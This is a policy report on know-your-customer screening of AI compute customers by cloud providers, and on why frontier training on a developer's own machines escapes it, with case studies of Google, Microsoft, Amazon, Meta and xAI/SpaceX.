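# Frontier AI models trained on the developer's own computers, and what customer screening by cloud providers can and cannot cover

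## What customer screening by compute providers is, and why in-house training sits outside it

Customer screening by compute providers is a proposed way to oversee advanced AI. Compute providers are companies that give others access to large amounts of computing power, usually as a cloud service. They would have to establish who their biggest customers are and who controls them, keep records of what those customers use, and report some of them to the government. Writers on AI policy mostly call this "know your customer", or KYC, the banking term for similar checks on account holders.

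Customer screening works when one company trains an AI model on another company's machines. That arrangement is common, but a developer that owns its machines has no supplier to screen it. Google trains its Gemini models on machines it owns, and Meta and xAI own most of the machines they use. Microsoft and Amazon, which run the other two big American clouds besides Google's, also build large models.

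### Training runs and how to measure them

A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large set of adjustable numbers. During a training run, computers feed the model text or other data, measure how badly it predicts the next piece, and adjust the numbers to make its predictions slightly better. They repeat this for weeks or months. "Compute" is the field's term for the computing power this uses.

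The computation used to train a model is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A training run uses a total number of FLOP, while a chip has a speed in FLOP per second, and the two relate as distance does to speed. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations per second (a one followed by fifteen zeros) would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. Real clusters run below their top speed, so they would take longer.

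Regulators care about training compute because it roughly tracks what a model can do. In many areas of AI, a model's performance on its training task improves predictably as compute grows, which researchers call a scaling law. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) estimates that the compute behind leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years. Lawmakers have responded with compute thresholds, amounts of training compute above which a legal duty begins. The EU's AI Act attaches extra requirements to general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reporting above 10^26 FLOP.

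Training compute is a crude measure of what a model can do. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with fewer than 10^23 operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 took. Any oversight scheme based on compute, including customer screening, will therefore miss small specialised models. Supporters of these schemes generally accept this and aim them at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models or ones close to them.

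Frontier AI models are trained on accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large training run uses thousands or tens of thousands of them. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so developers prefer one big, tightly connected cluster to the same number of chips spread out. Such a cluster needs a data centre, a building with a lot of electricity, cooling and network cable.

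### Renting the machines or owning them

A developer can rent this equipment, usually through infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The cloud company owns the building and the chips, and the customer runs its own software on them remotely and pays by the chip-hour. According to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), renting is attractive because a data centre costs a lot up front, and a company that runs many of them can run each one more cheaply. Owning the machines makes sense mainly for a company that already builds data centres. The biggest of these companies are called hyperscalers, and the four that matter most here are Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta.

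A training run is rented if the machines come from outside the developer's corporate group, and in-house if the group owns or controls them. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their machines, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. xAI, now part of SpaceX, mostly uses its own Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee.

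Customers who rent AI compute have few providers to choose from. Epoch AI estimates that the four hyperscalers and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### The model in banking

Customer screening comes from the fight against money laundering. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, use the American version as their template. Under the Bank Secrecy Act and later amendments, a US financial institution must identify its customers, find the people who ultimately own or control a corporate customer (its "beneficial owners"), look more closely at customers who seem risky, monitor their accounts, and report suspicious activity. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network receives the reports and enforces these duties. The government cannot follow every launderer,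 but most large sums pass at some point through a bank, which keeps records.

Two problems with bank reporting could recur in any system that copies the model. Regulators did not enforce the Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and banks mostly ignored them until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Once banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, some customers also avoided the rule by splitting their money into smaller amounts across days and accounts. Congress had to address this practice, known as structuring, separately.

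Cloud companies resemble banks in the ways that matter for customer screening. Frontier training needs so many chips that nobody can do it inconspicuously, and only a few companies can supply them. To send a bill, the supplier has to know who is paying and for how much computing power. It can also cut off service. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit, emphasizes that cloud customers get computing power only from moment to moment, so the provider can restrict it or shut it off at any stage. A government has no such control over a chip after allowing its export.

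Two separate worries made customer screening attractive in 2023. US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced American chips, but not from renting the same chips over the internet. Officials and researchers had also begun to fear that the next generation of models might help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, wherever the developer was based. Microsoft, which would have been one of the companies doing the screening, had already called publicly for a know-your-customer (KYC) rule.

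### The 2023 proposal

Janet Egan, then at the Harvard Kennedy School, and Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that the US government require compute providers to screen their customers. They mainly meant cloud companies, and named Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The requirement would apply only to services with enough chips of the right type for a customer to exceed a threshold.

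The proposed threshold was the amount of compute used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Only a handful of models would have reached it. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so any customer covered by the rule could afford the paperwork. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

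The provider could apply the rule without looking at a customer's code or data. It already counts chip-hours for billing and knows the speed of each chip, so it can estimate how many FLOP the customer has used. Egan and Heim wanted warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim did not expect this to happen often, since an order for thousands of GPUs involves a sales negotiation well in advance, and most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more.

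Measuring a training run by chip-hours has an acknowledged flaw. Developers experiment before and during a big run, so the compute a customer rents for a project may be two to four times what the final training run uses. A provider that sees only chip-hours cannot easily tell the experiments from the final run. It may also struggle to tell training from inference (running a finished model), although the type of cluster and the way its chips connect give some indication.

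The checks resemble a bank's. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, directors and tax number, along with the names, birth dates, nationalities and home addresses of its key personnel and beneficial owners, and would verify these against government registries. The customer would also state in broad terms what it wanted the compute for, and the provider would watch for use that did not match. Providers would share information with one another to catch customers who split a project between them, the equivalent of structuring in banking.

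Providers would report to the government only those customers that matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Egan and Heim's possible markers include a place on a US sanctions or export blacklist, strong links to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, and a request for far more compute than the most advanced models normally take. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would run the scheme and could order a provider to pause or end a customer's access. For a frontier developer with none of these markers, the provider would keep records that investigators could use later, but would not routinely send them to the government. So even fully implemented, the scheme would not have given officials an automatic list of every frontier training run.

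Heim, Fist and colleagues later extended the idea by giving the provider the roles of securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) keeps the rule that unverified users get no compute above a threshold, and suggests tying that rule to compute licensing or to a mechanism for pausing AI development.

American law has moved more slowly and has focused on China. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule issued in November by the Commerce Department's export-control arm, the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires licences for advanced chips that go to overseas data centres supplying large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau and certain other countries. Exporters must now obtain records of the foreign data centre's own customer checks, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access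 to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, and a data centre that will not provide enough information is a warning sign. The rule addresses the first of the two worries from 2023 but does little about the second.

### Where the check disappears

The 2023 scheme is based on the premise that developers rent their computers. Egan and Heim wrote that AI takes so much compute that most developers cannot practically build and run their own data centres, and must therefore rent. This is surely right for most developers, but the scheme is meant to monitor the few companies at the frontier, and only some of them have to rent.

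Of the five developers with the most compute, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent it, while Google, Meta and xAI do not. The two groups use similar amounts. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, while the frontier labs inside Google and Meta used very roughly 15%, and xAI used a few points more. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. They cover research and inference as well as training, so they are only a rough guide to where training happens, but they are enough to show that in-house training is more than a marginal case.

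Suppose Anthropic trains a model on Amazon's chips. Anthropic is a separate company under contract with Amazon, so Amazon can check Anthropic's company documents and owners. Amazon meters the chips to charge for them, so a company outside Anthropic knows roughly how much compute the run has used. If Anthropic refused to answer questions, Amazon could withhold the chips.

Now suppose Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, trains a Gemini model of the same size on Google's TPUs. Google very likely meters these chips too, because it has to divide them between the lab, its search and advertising systems, and its cloud customers. But everyone who sees the total usage works for the same corporate group as the people training the model. Google would be verifying its own identity, and any report it made to the government would be about itself. Anthropic also rents from Google, so Google would have to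 screen Anthropic while its own lab trained with no equivalent outside check.

More developers may come to train on their own computers, as Google does. OpenAI and Anthropic are both reportedly interested in owning machines, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Egan and Heim recognized in 2023 that customer screening doesn't cover in-house training. They left the problem unsolved but suggested that companies using their own compute might keep records too.

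People disagree about whether the missing check leaves a gap in oversight, or whether duties on developers and outside observation can make up for it. One view is that other rules already cover in-house training and that customer screening was only meant for unfamiliar customers. Google's identity is already known, and the FLOP in a training run count under a law like the EU's AI Act regardless of who owns the chips. The opposing view is that a supplier does more than identify the customer, because it can also measure the run independently of the developer and cut off access to the computers. Without a supplier, officials depend largely on what the developer chooses to report, and Heim, Fist and colleagues warned in 2024 that self-reporting by AI companies may not always be reliable.

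## Establishing which models Google, Microsoft and Amazon trained on their own machines

To find out whether an outside supplier saw a training run, an official has to ask about that particular run. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own some of the world's largest data centres, but big cloud companies also rent capacity from smaller ones, so ownership does not prove that a given model was trained in-house. CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, disclosed before listing its shares in 2025 that Microsoft was its largest customer. If Microsoft trained a model on CoreWeave's machines, CoreWeave could screen Microsoft and meter the run, just as Amazon can with Anthropic.

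To find out which models a company trained on its own machines, an analyst usually has to piece together public evidence from model cards (short documents describing a model's purpose, testing and limits), technical reports, launch announcements and interviews. Developers produce this material mainly for customers and researchers, who care more about which chips trained a model than about who owns the data center.

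### A procedure for classifying a run

The procedure establishes five facts about a run and then classifies it.

1. Name the company that developed the model, and trace it to its ultimate parent.
2. Find out who owns the servers and the chips inside them.
3. Find out who operates the site: who runs the machines day to day, meters their use and could switch them off.
4. Identify the chip.
5. Find the contract that gave the developer access to the machines, or establish that there was none.

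Whether the run counts as in-house or rented then depends on who owned or controlled the machines. It counts as mixed if the developer used both kinds of machine for the same model. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether anyone outside the group could have measured and stopped the run, as a supplier could.

The developer named on a model card may be a subsidiary of the company that owns the machines. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) names Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, of Dublin, as the image generator's developer. That company belongs to Microsoft, so a run on Microsoft's machines would still be in-house, although the Dublin address may affect which country's regulator is responsible. Microsoft also owns shares in OpenAI but does not control it, so OpenAI is renting when it trains on Microsoft's machines.

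Whether a training run counts as in-house depends more on who controls the chips than on who owns the building. If Microsoft trains a model on its own GPUs in a leased building, the run is in-house, because the landlord may see the electricity bill but does not run the chips and cannot tell one project from another. If CoreWeave owns and runs the GPUs and Microsoft's engineers log in remotely, the run is rented, even if Microsoft has booked the whole site for ten years.

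The chip a model was trained on is sometimes good evidence of who owned the machine. Anyone with enough money can buy Nvidia's GPUs, so a developer that names only an Nvidia chip has not revealed whose machine it used. A custom accelerator, which a company designs mainly for its own data centres, narrows the field but does not identify the developer. Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Stock Rises On New Chip Debut Aimed At Nvidia And Google* reports that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has dedicated many of its Trainium chips to Anthropic, so a model trained on Trainium may be Amazon's or Anthropic's. Custom chips will also become weaker evidence of the owner if companies start to sell them. Once Anthropic owns TPUs, as it planned to in 2026, a TPU will no longer imply a Google machine.

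Developers train large models in stages and can use different machines for each. In pre-training, usually the longest stage, the model learns to predict text. In post-training, the developer adjusts the model using examples of good answers and rewards for solving problems. An analyst should classify each stage separately before classifying the model as a whole.

Sometimes a second company joins partway through training. Amazon's Nova Forge service lets customers add their own data while a Nova model is still in training, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* (2025), and Reddit used it to build a model that helps moderate its forums. Amazon's share of the training is in-house, but Reddit's share is a rented run supplied by Amazon, so customer screening could cover it.

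Launch coverage often describes the chips that run a finished model, which may differ from the chips that trained it. The term "in-house" also does not necessarily mean that the company owned the computers. Journalists and companies use it to mean that a company's own staff built the model, as TechSpot's *Microsoft debuts in-house AI models as it builds independence from OpenAI* (2025) does for MAI-1-preview, Microsoft's first large text model of its own. Microsoft AI (2026) uses it for the processing of training data in its technical report on a later model, MAI-Thinking-1.

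The evidence on each point falls into one of three grades.

A fact is documented if the developer has stated it about that particular training run. It is inferred if it follows from other facts, such as the developer's usual practice, and undisclosed if the developer has left it out.

### Google

Google is the easiest of the three to classify. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (November 2025) states that Google trained the model on its own Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). It adds that TPUs come in large clusters called TPU Pods, and that Google can spread a training run over many of them.

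Google probably trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own machines, although "Google's" TPUs could mean TPUs that it designed rather than ones that it owned. In its 2023 technical report on the first Gemini models, Google wrote that it trained the largest, Gemini Ultra, on TPUs that it owned in several data centres. Epoch AI also found that Google owns most of its compute, and Google would have little reason to rent chips it designed from another company.

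Google does not name the data centre or give the number of chips in the card's hardware passage. There may not be a single site to name, since Google trained Gemini Ultra across more than one data centre. The missing details do not change the classification, but they leave an outsider with little to check it against. Google has released newer Gemini models since Gemini 3 Pro, and an analyst should read the hardware passage in each new card instead of assuming that the answer is the same, although a move away from TPUs would be surprising.

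### Microsoft

Microsoft has published more about how many chips it uses, and less evidence of who owns them. It trained its MAI models (named after Microsoft AI, the division that builds them) on Nvidia hardware, so the type of chip does not show who owned the machines.

Microsoft AI announced MAI-1-preview on 28 August 2025. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, reported from an interview with Mustafa Suleyman, the division's head, that it had trained the model on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs. Suleyman said his team was already building the next versions with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips in some of the world's largest data centres, but Albergotti did not quote him on whose data centres they were.

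Those next versions arrived in June 2026, when Microsoft presented seven of its own models, including MAI-Thinking-1, at its Build conference. Microsoft made MAI-Thinking-1 by fine-tuning an earlier model, MAI-Base-1. According to *MAI-1*, a page of technical notes on Glenn K. Lockwood's website, Microsoft trained MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200 GPUs on a single network, "probably" at its Arizona supercomputer. The single network suggests that one operator ran all the chips in one place. The Arizona location is the notes' own inference.

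Some circumstantial evidence supports this. On its technical community site, Microsoft describes connecting 8,192 GB200 GPUs for MLPerf Training, an industry benchmark that measures how fast a system can train a standard model. It links the result to Fairwater, its name for a group of data centres designed for frontier training. So Microsoft could assemble a cluster of the right size and type in its own cloud. The matching number is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers often choose powers of two, such as 8,192, when they divide up a large job.

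The largest run so far produced MAI-Base-2. Microsoft pre-trained it over 38 days in August and September 2026 on 16,000 GB200 GPUs, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). Microsoft was still post-training the model when it announced the results on 15 October. Microsoft AI published its own account, *Frontier Pre-training at Microsoft AI* (2026), the same day. Exame's report gives the chip, the dates and the size of the model, but not the data centre or its owner.

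A month later, Microsoft launched a programming model, MAI Code 2, at its Ignite conference. Given the timing, it could plausibly have been built from MAI-Base-2, but InfoCity's *Microsoft выпустил ИИ-модель MAI Code 2* (2026) does not connect the two or mention any training chips.

Microsoft has its own accelerator, Maia, but the documented training chips for its models are all Nvidia's. Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reports that the company's models deliver 1.4 times as much performance per watt when they run on the Maia 200, which is a measure of running finished models.

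Microsoft most likely trained MAI-Base-1 and MAI-Base-2 on its own machines. It has suitable clusters, and it built Fairwater for jobs like a long run on 16,000 linked GPUs. But the evidence does not rule out that Microsoft leased the machines from a company like CoreWeave, in which case that company would have metered the run. Microsoft could settle the question by saying who owned and operated the cluster.

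### Why Microsoft began training its own models

For several years Microsoft had little need for a frontier model of its own because it got its most capable models from OpenAI. According to TechSpot, Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI, whose GPT models powered features in Bing and Windows. OpenAI in turn agreed to run its models only in Microsoft's data centres.

By August 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI were each guarding against relying too much on the other. OpenAI was also using CoreWeave, Google and Oracle, and Microsoft had named OpenAI as a competitor in its annual report. In 2024 Microsoft had hired Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind, along with much of the staff of his start-up Inflection AI. When he presented MAI-1-preview, Suleyman told Albergotti that a company of Microsoft's size needed the expertise to build the strongest models in the world. Microsoft was still some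 way from doing so, as MAI-1-preview ranked 13th on LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers.

In October 2025 the companies announced new contract terms that allowed Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) alone or with other partners. They revised the contract again in April 2026. According to Exame, Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but it was no longer exclusive. Microsoft remained OpenAI's main cloud partner and a shareholder.

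Microsoft trained its own models even though its licence to OpenAI's technology lasts until 2032. The clearest reason is cost. Microsoft puts AI features into Excel, Outlook and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, and each time somebody uses them it has to pay for computing power or for another company's model. In July 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that one of the small MAI models matched OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks at a much lower cost. He also said that every model is replaceable, and that using several protects Microsoft's services when it has to change supplier.

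Microsoft made a similar case for MAI Code 2 in November. InfoCity reports that in Microsoft's internal tests, the model reached 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at about a twentieth of the price. Microsoft's comparisons deserve some caution, because it also promoted MAI-Thinking-1 as a match for leading models on software engineering, whereas The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) judged from the published benchmarks that it was roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from 2025. Even so, in about 15 months Microsoft went from a model in 13th place to one that it compares with the best available. The savings grow with the number of users, which gives Microsoft a continuing reason to train its own models.

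### Amazon

Amazon launched its Nova family of large models in December 2024, following its earlier Titan family. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Langford, Shah and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on the first Nova models, lists the company's AGI team as lead author. According to *Nova (Amazon)*, a secondary source on systems-analysis.ru, Amazon trained these models on clusters in its own cloud, using first-generation Trainium chips and Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs. AWS supplied all of these chips, so using different types does not make this a mixed run.

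Amazon's developers managed the clusters with Elastic Kubernetes Service, which AWS also sells to outside customers. They therefore appear to have used much the same service that a customer would, and AWS probably has the same kind of usage records for them.

Amazon released the second generation of its Nova models in December 2025. In its technical report, Amazon describes four Nova 2 models: Lite, Pro, Omni and the speech model Sonic. It launched them at the same event as its Trainium3 chip, but The Decoder described the chip as a product for customers and did not report that Amazon used it to train Nova 2.

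After that, Amazon released no major new model for some time. Peter DeSantis, a senior vice president at AWS, said the company had needed time to retool and planned to release more (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026). On 1 December 2026, Amazon launched Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, the numbers set during training. Ergo is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it on their own machines.

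In *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon credits the model to a team called Frontier Model Research and places it close to the frontier. On Amazon's private software engineering tests, Ergo scored 65.4, against 58.6 for the best rival open-weight model and 85.3 for Claude Opus 5.5. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. Amazon ran all these tests itself.

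Press accounts conflict on Trainium's role in Ergo. ITPro's *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) reports that Amazon trained the model on Trainium3SR, a chip it unveiled at the same conference. But both that article and CNA's *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* say Amazon designed Trainium3SR for inference. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo* reports more narrowly that Amazon used several kinds of accelerator, including Trainium, during post-training.

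Mint's version is easier to believe. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer at AWS, told ITPro that Amazon had "co-developed" Ergo with its Trainium chips and spent a lot of time optimising the cost and speed of inference. A journalist could easily take that to mean Trainium3SR trained the model. An inference chip may also have helped in post-training, when the model generates a great many answers and developers reward it for the good ones. That would still be very different from pre-training a trillion-parameter model.

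None of these accounts identifies the chips or the site that Amazon used for pre-training. Amazon could have used Trainium, Nvidia GPUs or both. The customer-facing version of Ergo runs on Trainium3 in Amazon's Bedrock service, but this is again evidence about how the model is run, not how it was trained. Amazon probably trained Ergo on its own machines, because it is the largest seller of rented computing power and used its own cloud for the first Nova models. This is an inference from the company's habits, as there is no direct public statement about this run.

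### The other roles these companies play

All three companies also supply their competitors. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, has invested in Anthropic since at least 2023, and expected to sell it TPUs. Microsoft is OpenAI's main cloud partner, owns shares in it and has a licence to its models, but also sells competing models to the same businesses. Microsoft keeps its Maia chips largely for its own data centres. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and rents it Trainium chips. According to CNA, Amazon expects revenue from its chip business to be "significantly higher" in a year. In December 2026 it published a chart comparing Ergo with Anthropic's best model.

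In-house and rented training runs can take place in the same data centre, on the same type of chip. Evidence about a site, such as its size or electricity use, therefore cannot show whether Amazon or Anthropic was training there in a given month. Only the usage records, which Amazon holds, can show that.

The table gives the position in December 2026 for one recent large model from each company.

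| Company | Large model | Training chip | Who owns the site | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 (newer Gemini models exist) | TPU, as stated by Google | Site undisclosed; almost certainly Google | Strong: Google states the chip, and ownership follows from its consistent practice |
| Microsoft | MAI-Base-2, pre-trained August to September 2026 | Nvidia GB200, as reported by Exame | Site undisclosed; probably Microsoft | Moderate: the chip is well attested, but a leased cluster remains possible |
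| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | Pre-training chip unreported; several accelerators in post-training, including Trainium, according to Mint | Site undisclosed; probably Amazon | Moderate on ownership, which rests on past practice; weak on the chip |

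## Placing Meta and xAI, which built frontier clusters without a public cloud business

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have cloud customers, so a rule for cloud providers covers at least part of what they do. Meta and xAI built clusters of the same class for their own models and services, and for years neither sold computing power to anyone. During that time, a rule requiring providers to check every customer would have required nothing of them, because they had no cloud customers. They might not even have counted as providers in law, however much computing power they owned.

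Until April 2026, Meta and xAI both had frontier clusters but no public cloud business. By December this was true only of Meta, because SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, had begun renting out xAI's data centres on a very large scale.

### What Meta has built

Meta trained its earlier Llama models on its own machines. It used more than 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and that October its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that Llama 4 was training on a cluster of more than 100,000. In July 2025 he announced two much bigger sites. Prometheus, in Ohio, was to start up in 2026 and reach about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Hyperion, in Louisiana, could grow to five gigawatts over several years. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta follows SpaceX's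 playbook and builds a cloud business*.

In October 2025 Meta put Hyperion's buildings into a joint venture, 80% of which belongs to funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl, and agreed to lease them back. A training run there would still be in-house because Meta controls the chips, as Microsoft does when it trains in a leased building.

The Muse models have since replaced Llama as Meta's leading models. Meta introduced Muse Spark in April 2026 as the first product of a complete overhaul of its AI efforts. The chipmaker AMD also names Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer in its announcement *AMD и Meta разширяват своето стратегическо партньорство*. Glimmer is presumably a small model, since AMD supports it on personal computers.

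There is little evidence about which machines trained Meta's Muse models. AMD says that Meta uses AMD's Instinct GPUs for training, ranking and recommendation, but this may refer to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. AMD's support for the Muse models is for running them after training. Meta probably trained Muse Spark on its own machines, since Epoch AI found that Meta owns most of its compute. But Meta also rents a good deal, and may have used both owned and rented machines.

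### What xAI has built

xAI began by renting. In July 2024 its founder, Elon Musk, wrote that it had trained Grok 2 on 24,000 H100s from Oracle, and that it was building a system of 100,000 itself because this was the fastest way to get one. Oracle could have screened xAI and metered Grok 2. When xAI trained Grok 3 on its own cluster, it no longer had a supplier that could do either.

That cluster was Colossus, in Memphis, which SpaceX describes in the prospectus it filed in May 2026 before selling shares to the public. xAI brought the first part online in 122 days by reusing the shell of an existing building, and then built a second site, Colossus II. The power capacity of its AI computers rose from 0.3 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 0.8 a year later and about 1.0 in March 2026. The first site holds more than 220,000 Nvidia H100, H200 and GB200 GPUs, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX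 S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

SpaceX also wrote that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, whereas Microsoft and Amazon have not said where they trained their latest models.

SpaceX claims to have deployed the first "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", where "coherent" means that the chips can work together as one system. But the gigawatt is the total for both sites, and *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that delays and mismatched chips hampered SpaceX's attempts to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. A single Grok run may therefore be unable to use the whole gigawatt.

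### Who owns the machines inside SpaceX

SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February 2026. This hardly changes how to classify a Grok training run, because the developer and its computers are still in one corporate group. Before the purchase, xAI and a subsidiary held the machines, and SpaceX now owns both companies. The ultimate parent and the company that signs contracts with outsiders have changed. The merger also made the clusters easier to study, because SpaceX's shares now trade publicly and it has to publish accounts.

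However, in November 2025 the subsidiary, CTC, sold some of its AI equipment and immediately leased it back, which is a way of borrowing against it. The deal did not meet the accounting tests for a sale, so SpaceX records it as debt to a related party, about $4.5 billion at the end of 2025. A broader category of borrowing that includes such deals had doubled to $9.1 billion by the end of March 2026.

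An investor may therefore hold legal title to some of the machines at Colossus. A training run on them is still in-house, because SpaceX operates them and decides who uses them. But a rule that put duties on "the owner" might fall on a financing company that doesn't know what the chips are used for, so the rule would need to name whoever controls the machines.

xAI also still buys some computing power from others. SpaceX blames part of its AI division's losses on higher cloud computing costs, though it does not break out the amount. Epoch AI's finding that xAI mostly uses its own data centres suggests that the rented share is fairly small. SpaceX presents ownership as an advantage because it "eliminates external bottlenecks". A supplier that can check a customer and cut off its chips would be one of those bottlenecks.

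### SpaceX takes tenants

In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois* reports that the agreement covered about 325,000 GPUs, including all of Colossus 1, whose capacity Anthropic put at more than 300 megawatts. At Colossus 1's power per chip, 325,000 GPUs would draw about 440 megawatts, roughly two-fifths of the capacity SpaceX had reported in March.

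The two companies have since enlarged the deal. Anthropic disclosed in its listing documents that its payments could total $120.5 billion by 2029, according to *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска будет обслуживать Anthropic* (2026). The payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, which Anthropic expected by December 2026. Tesla Mag could not find the monthly figure in SpaceX's public documents, but Anthropic is a good source for it because it is the company paying.

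Google has also agreed to rent GPUs from SpaceX, paying $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029, according to IBTimes UK's *Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them*. *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, explains that the payments depended on SpaceX delivering 110,000 GPUs by the end of September. If Google trains a model on those chips, it will be using rented computers, even though it is the clearest example of a company that trains in-house.

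Reflection AI, a start-up that develops open-weight models, is a smaller tenant and will pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, signed up in April 2026, before Anthropic did.

SpaceX calls this a way to earn money from unused capacity, and it seems to have had plenty. IBTimes UK reported that less than half of Colossus's computing capacity was used during 2025. In August 2026 Musk temporarily renamed an engineering group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". Tesla Mag estimates that Anthropic pays $3.75 billion a quarter even at the original price, about twice what SpaceX's space business brought in during the third quarter.

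SpaceX does not run a public cloud in the usual sense, because it rents to a handful of companies under negotiated contracts. That makes little difference for customer screening, because Egan and Heim's scheme was aimed at the few customers big enough to train a frontier model, and SpaceX's largest customers are easily that big. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so 110,000 chips of at least that speed could perform 9.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Even at a third of full speed, they would perform more than three times 10^26 FLOP.

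### Meta rents more and has yet to sell

Meta has also considered selling computing power. In May 2026 Zuckerberg said this was "definitely on the table" and that companies approached Meta almost every week to buy some. Two months later Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business. Patria.cz's *Meta plánuje prodej přebytečného výpočetního výkonu. Akcie rostou o 6 %*, a Czech account of that report, says Meta could either host AI models, including its own, and charge developers to use them, or rent out raw computing power as CoreWeave does.

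Anthropic was the obvious candidate for first tenant, and it proposed a lease in June. According to CNA's *Meta, Anthropic in talks for potential $10 billion compute lease deal*, the lease could have been worth up to $10 billion over two years, but in July the talks were at an early stage and had become complicated because Meta did not have a business that sold computing power. In early December, Meta was still exploring a cloud business, according to Infobae's *Meta negocia alquilar chips de IA de Google* (2026). Meta had no confirmed outside tenant by then.

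Meta has also become a large customer of other companies' data centres. It has contracts with CoreWeave and with Nebius, a similar company, and the Nebius contract is worth up to $27 billion. Infobae reports that Meta was close to leasing about 375 megawatts of Google's TPUs for five years from Crux AI, a company set up by Google and the investment firm Blackstone. That is more than the power figure Anthropic gave for Colossus 1. Meta was also negotiating a separate contract with Google Cloud. Neither deal had been signed, and the terms could change.

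Meta has about $825 billion of future commitments, mostly for AI infrastructure. That total can include chips and buildings as well as leases, so it does not show how much of its compute Meta will rent. If Meta trains a Muse model on Crux's machines, Crux will be able to check Meta and measure the run, but nobody outside Meta will be able to do either if it trains the next one at Prometheus.

### What changes with the first tenant

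When a company like SpaceX takes its first tenant, it may become a provider under a screening law, depending on how the law defines the term. If it does, it has duties concerning that tenant, but they still don't cover the company's own training.

In May 2026, xAI was training Grok 5 at Colossus II, and Anthropic was about to start using GB200 chips there. Had the 2023 scheme been in force, SpaceX would have verified Anthropic's directors and owners and counted its chip-hours. According to The Deep Dive, Anthropic intended to use the capacity mainly for inference, to serve Claude's subscribers. The scheme would therefore have produced records on a customer mainly running inference, but no report on xAI's frontier training run.

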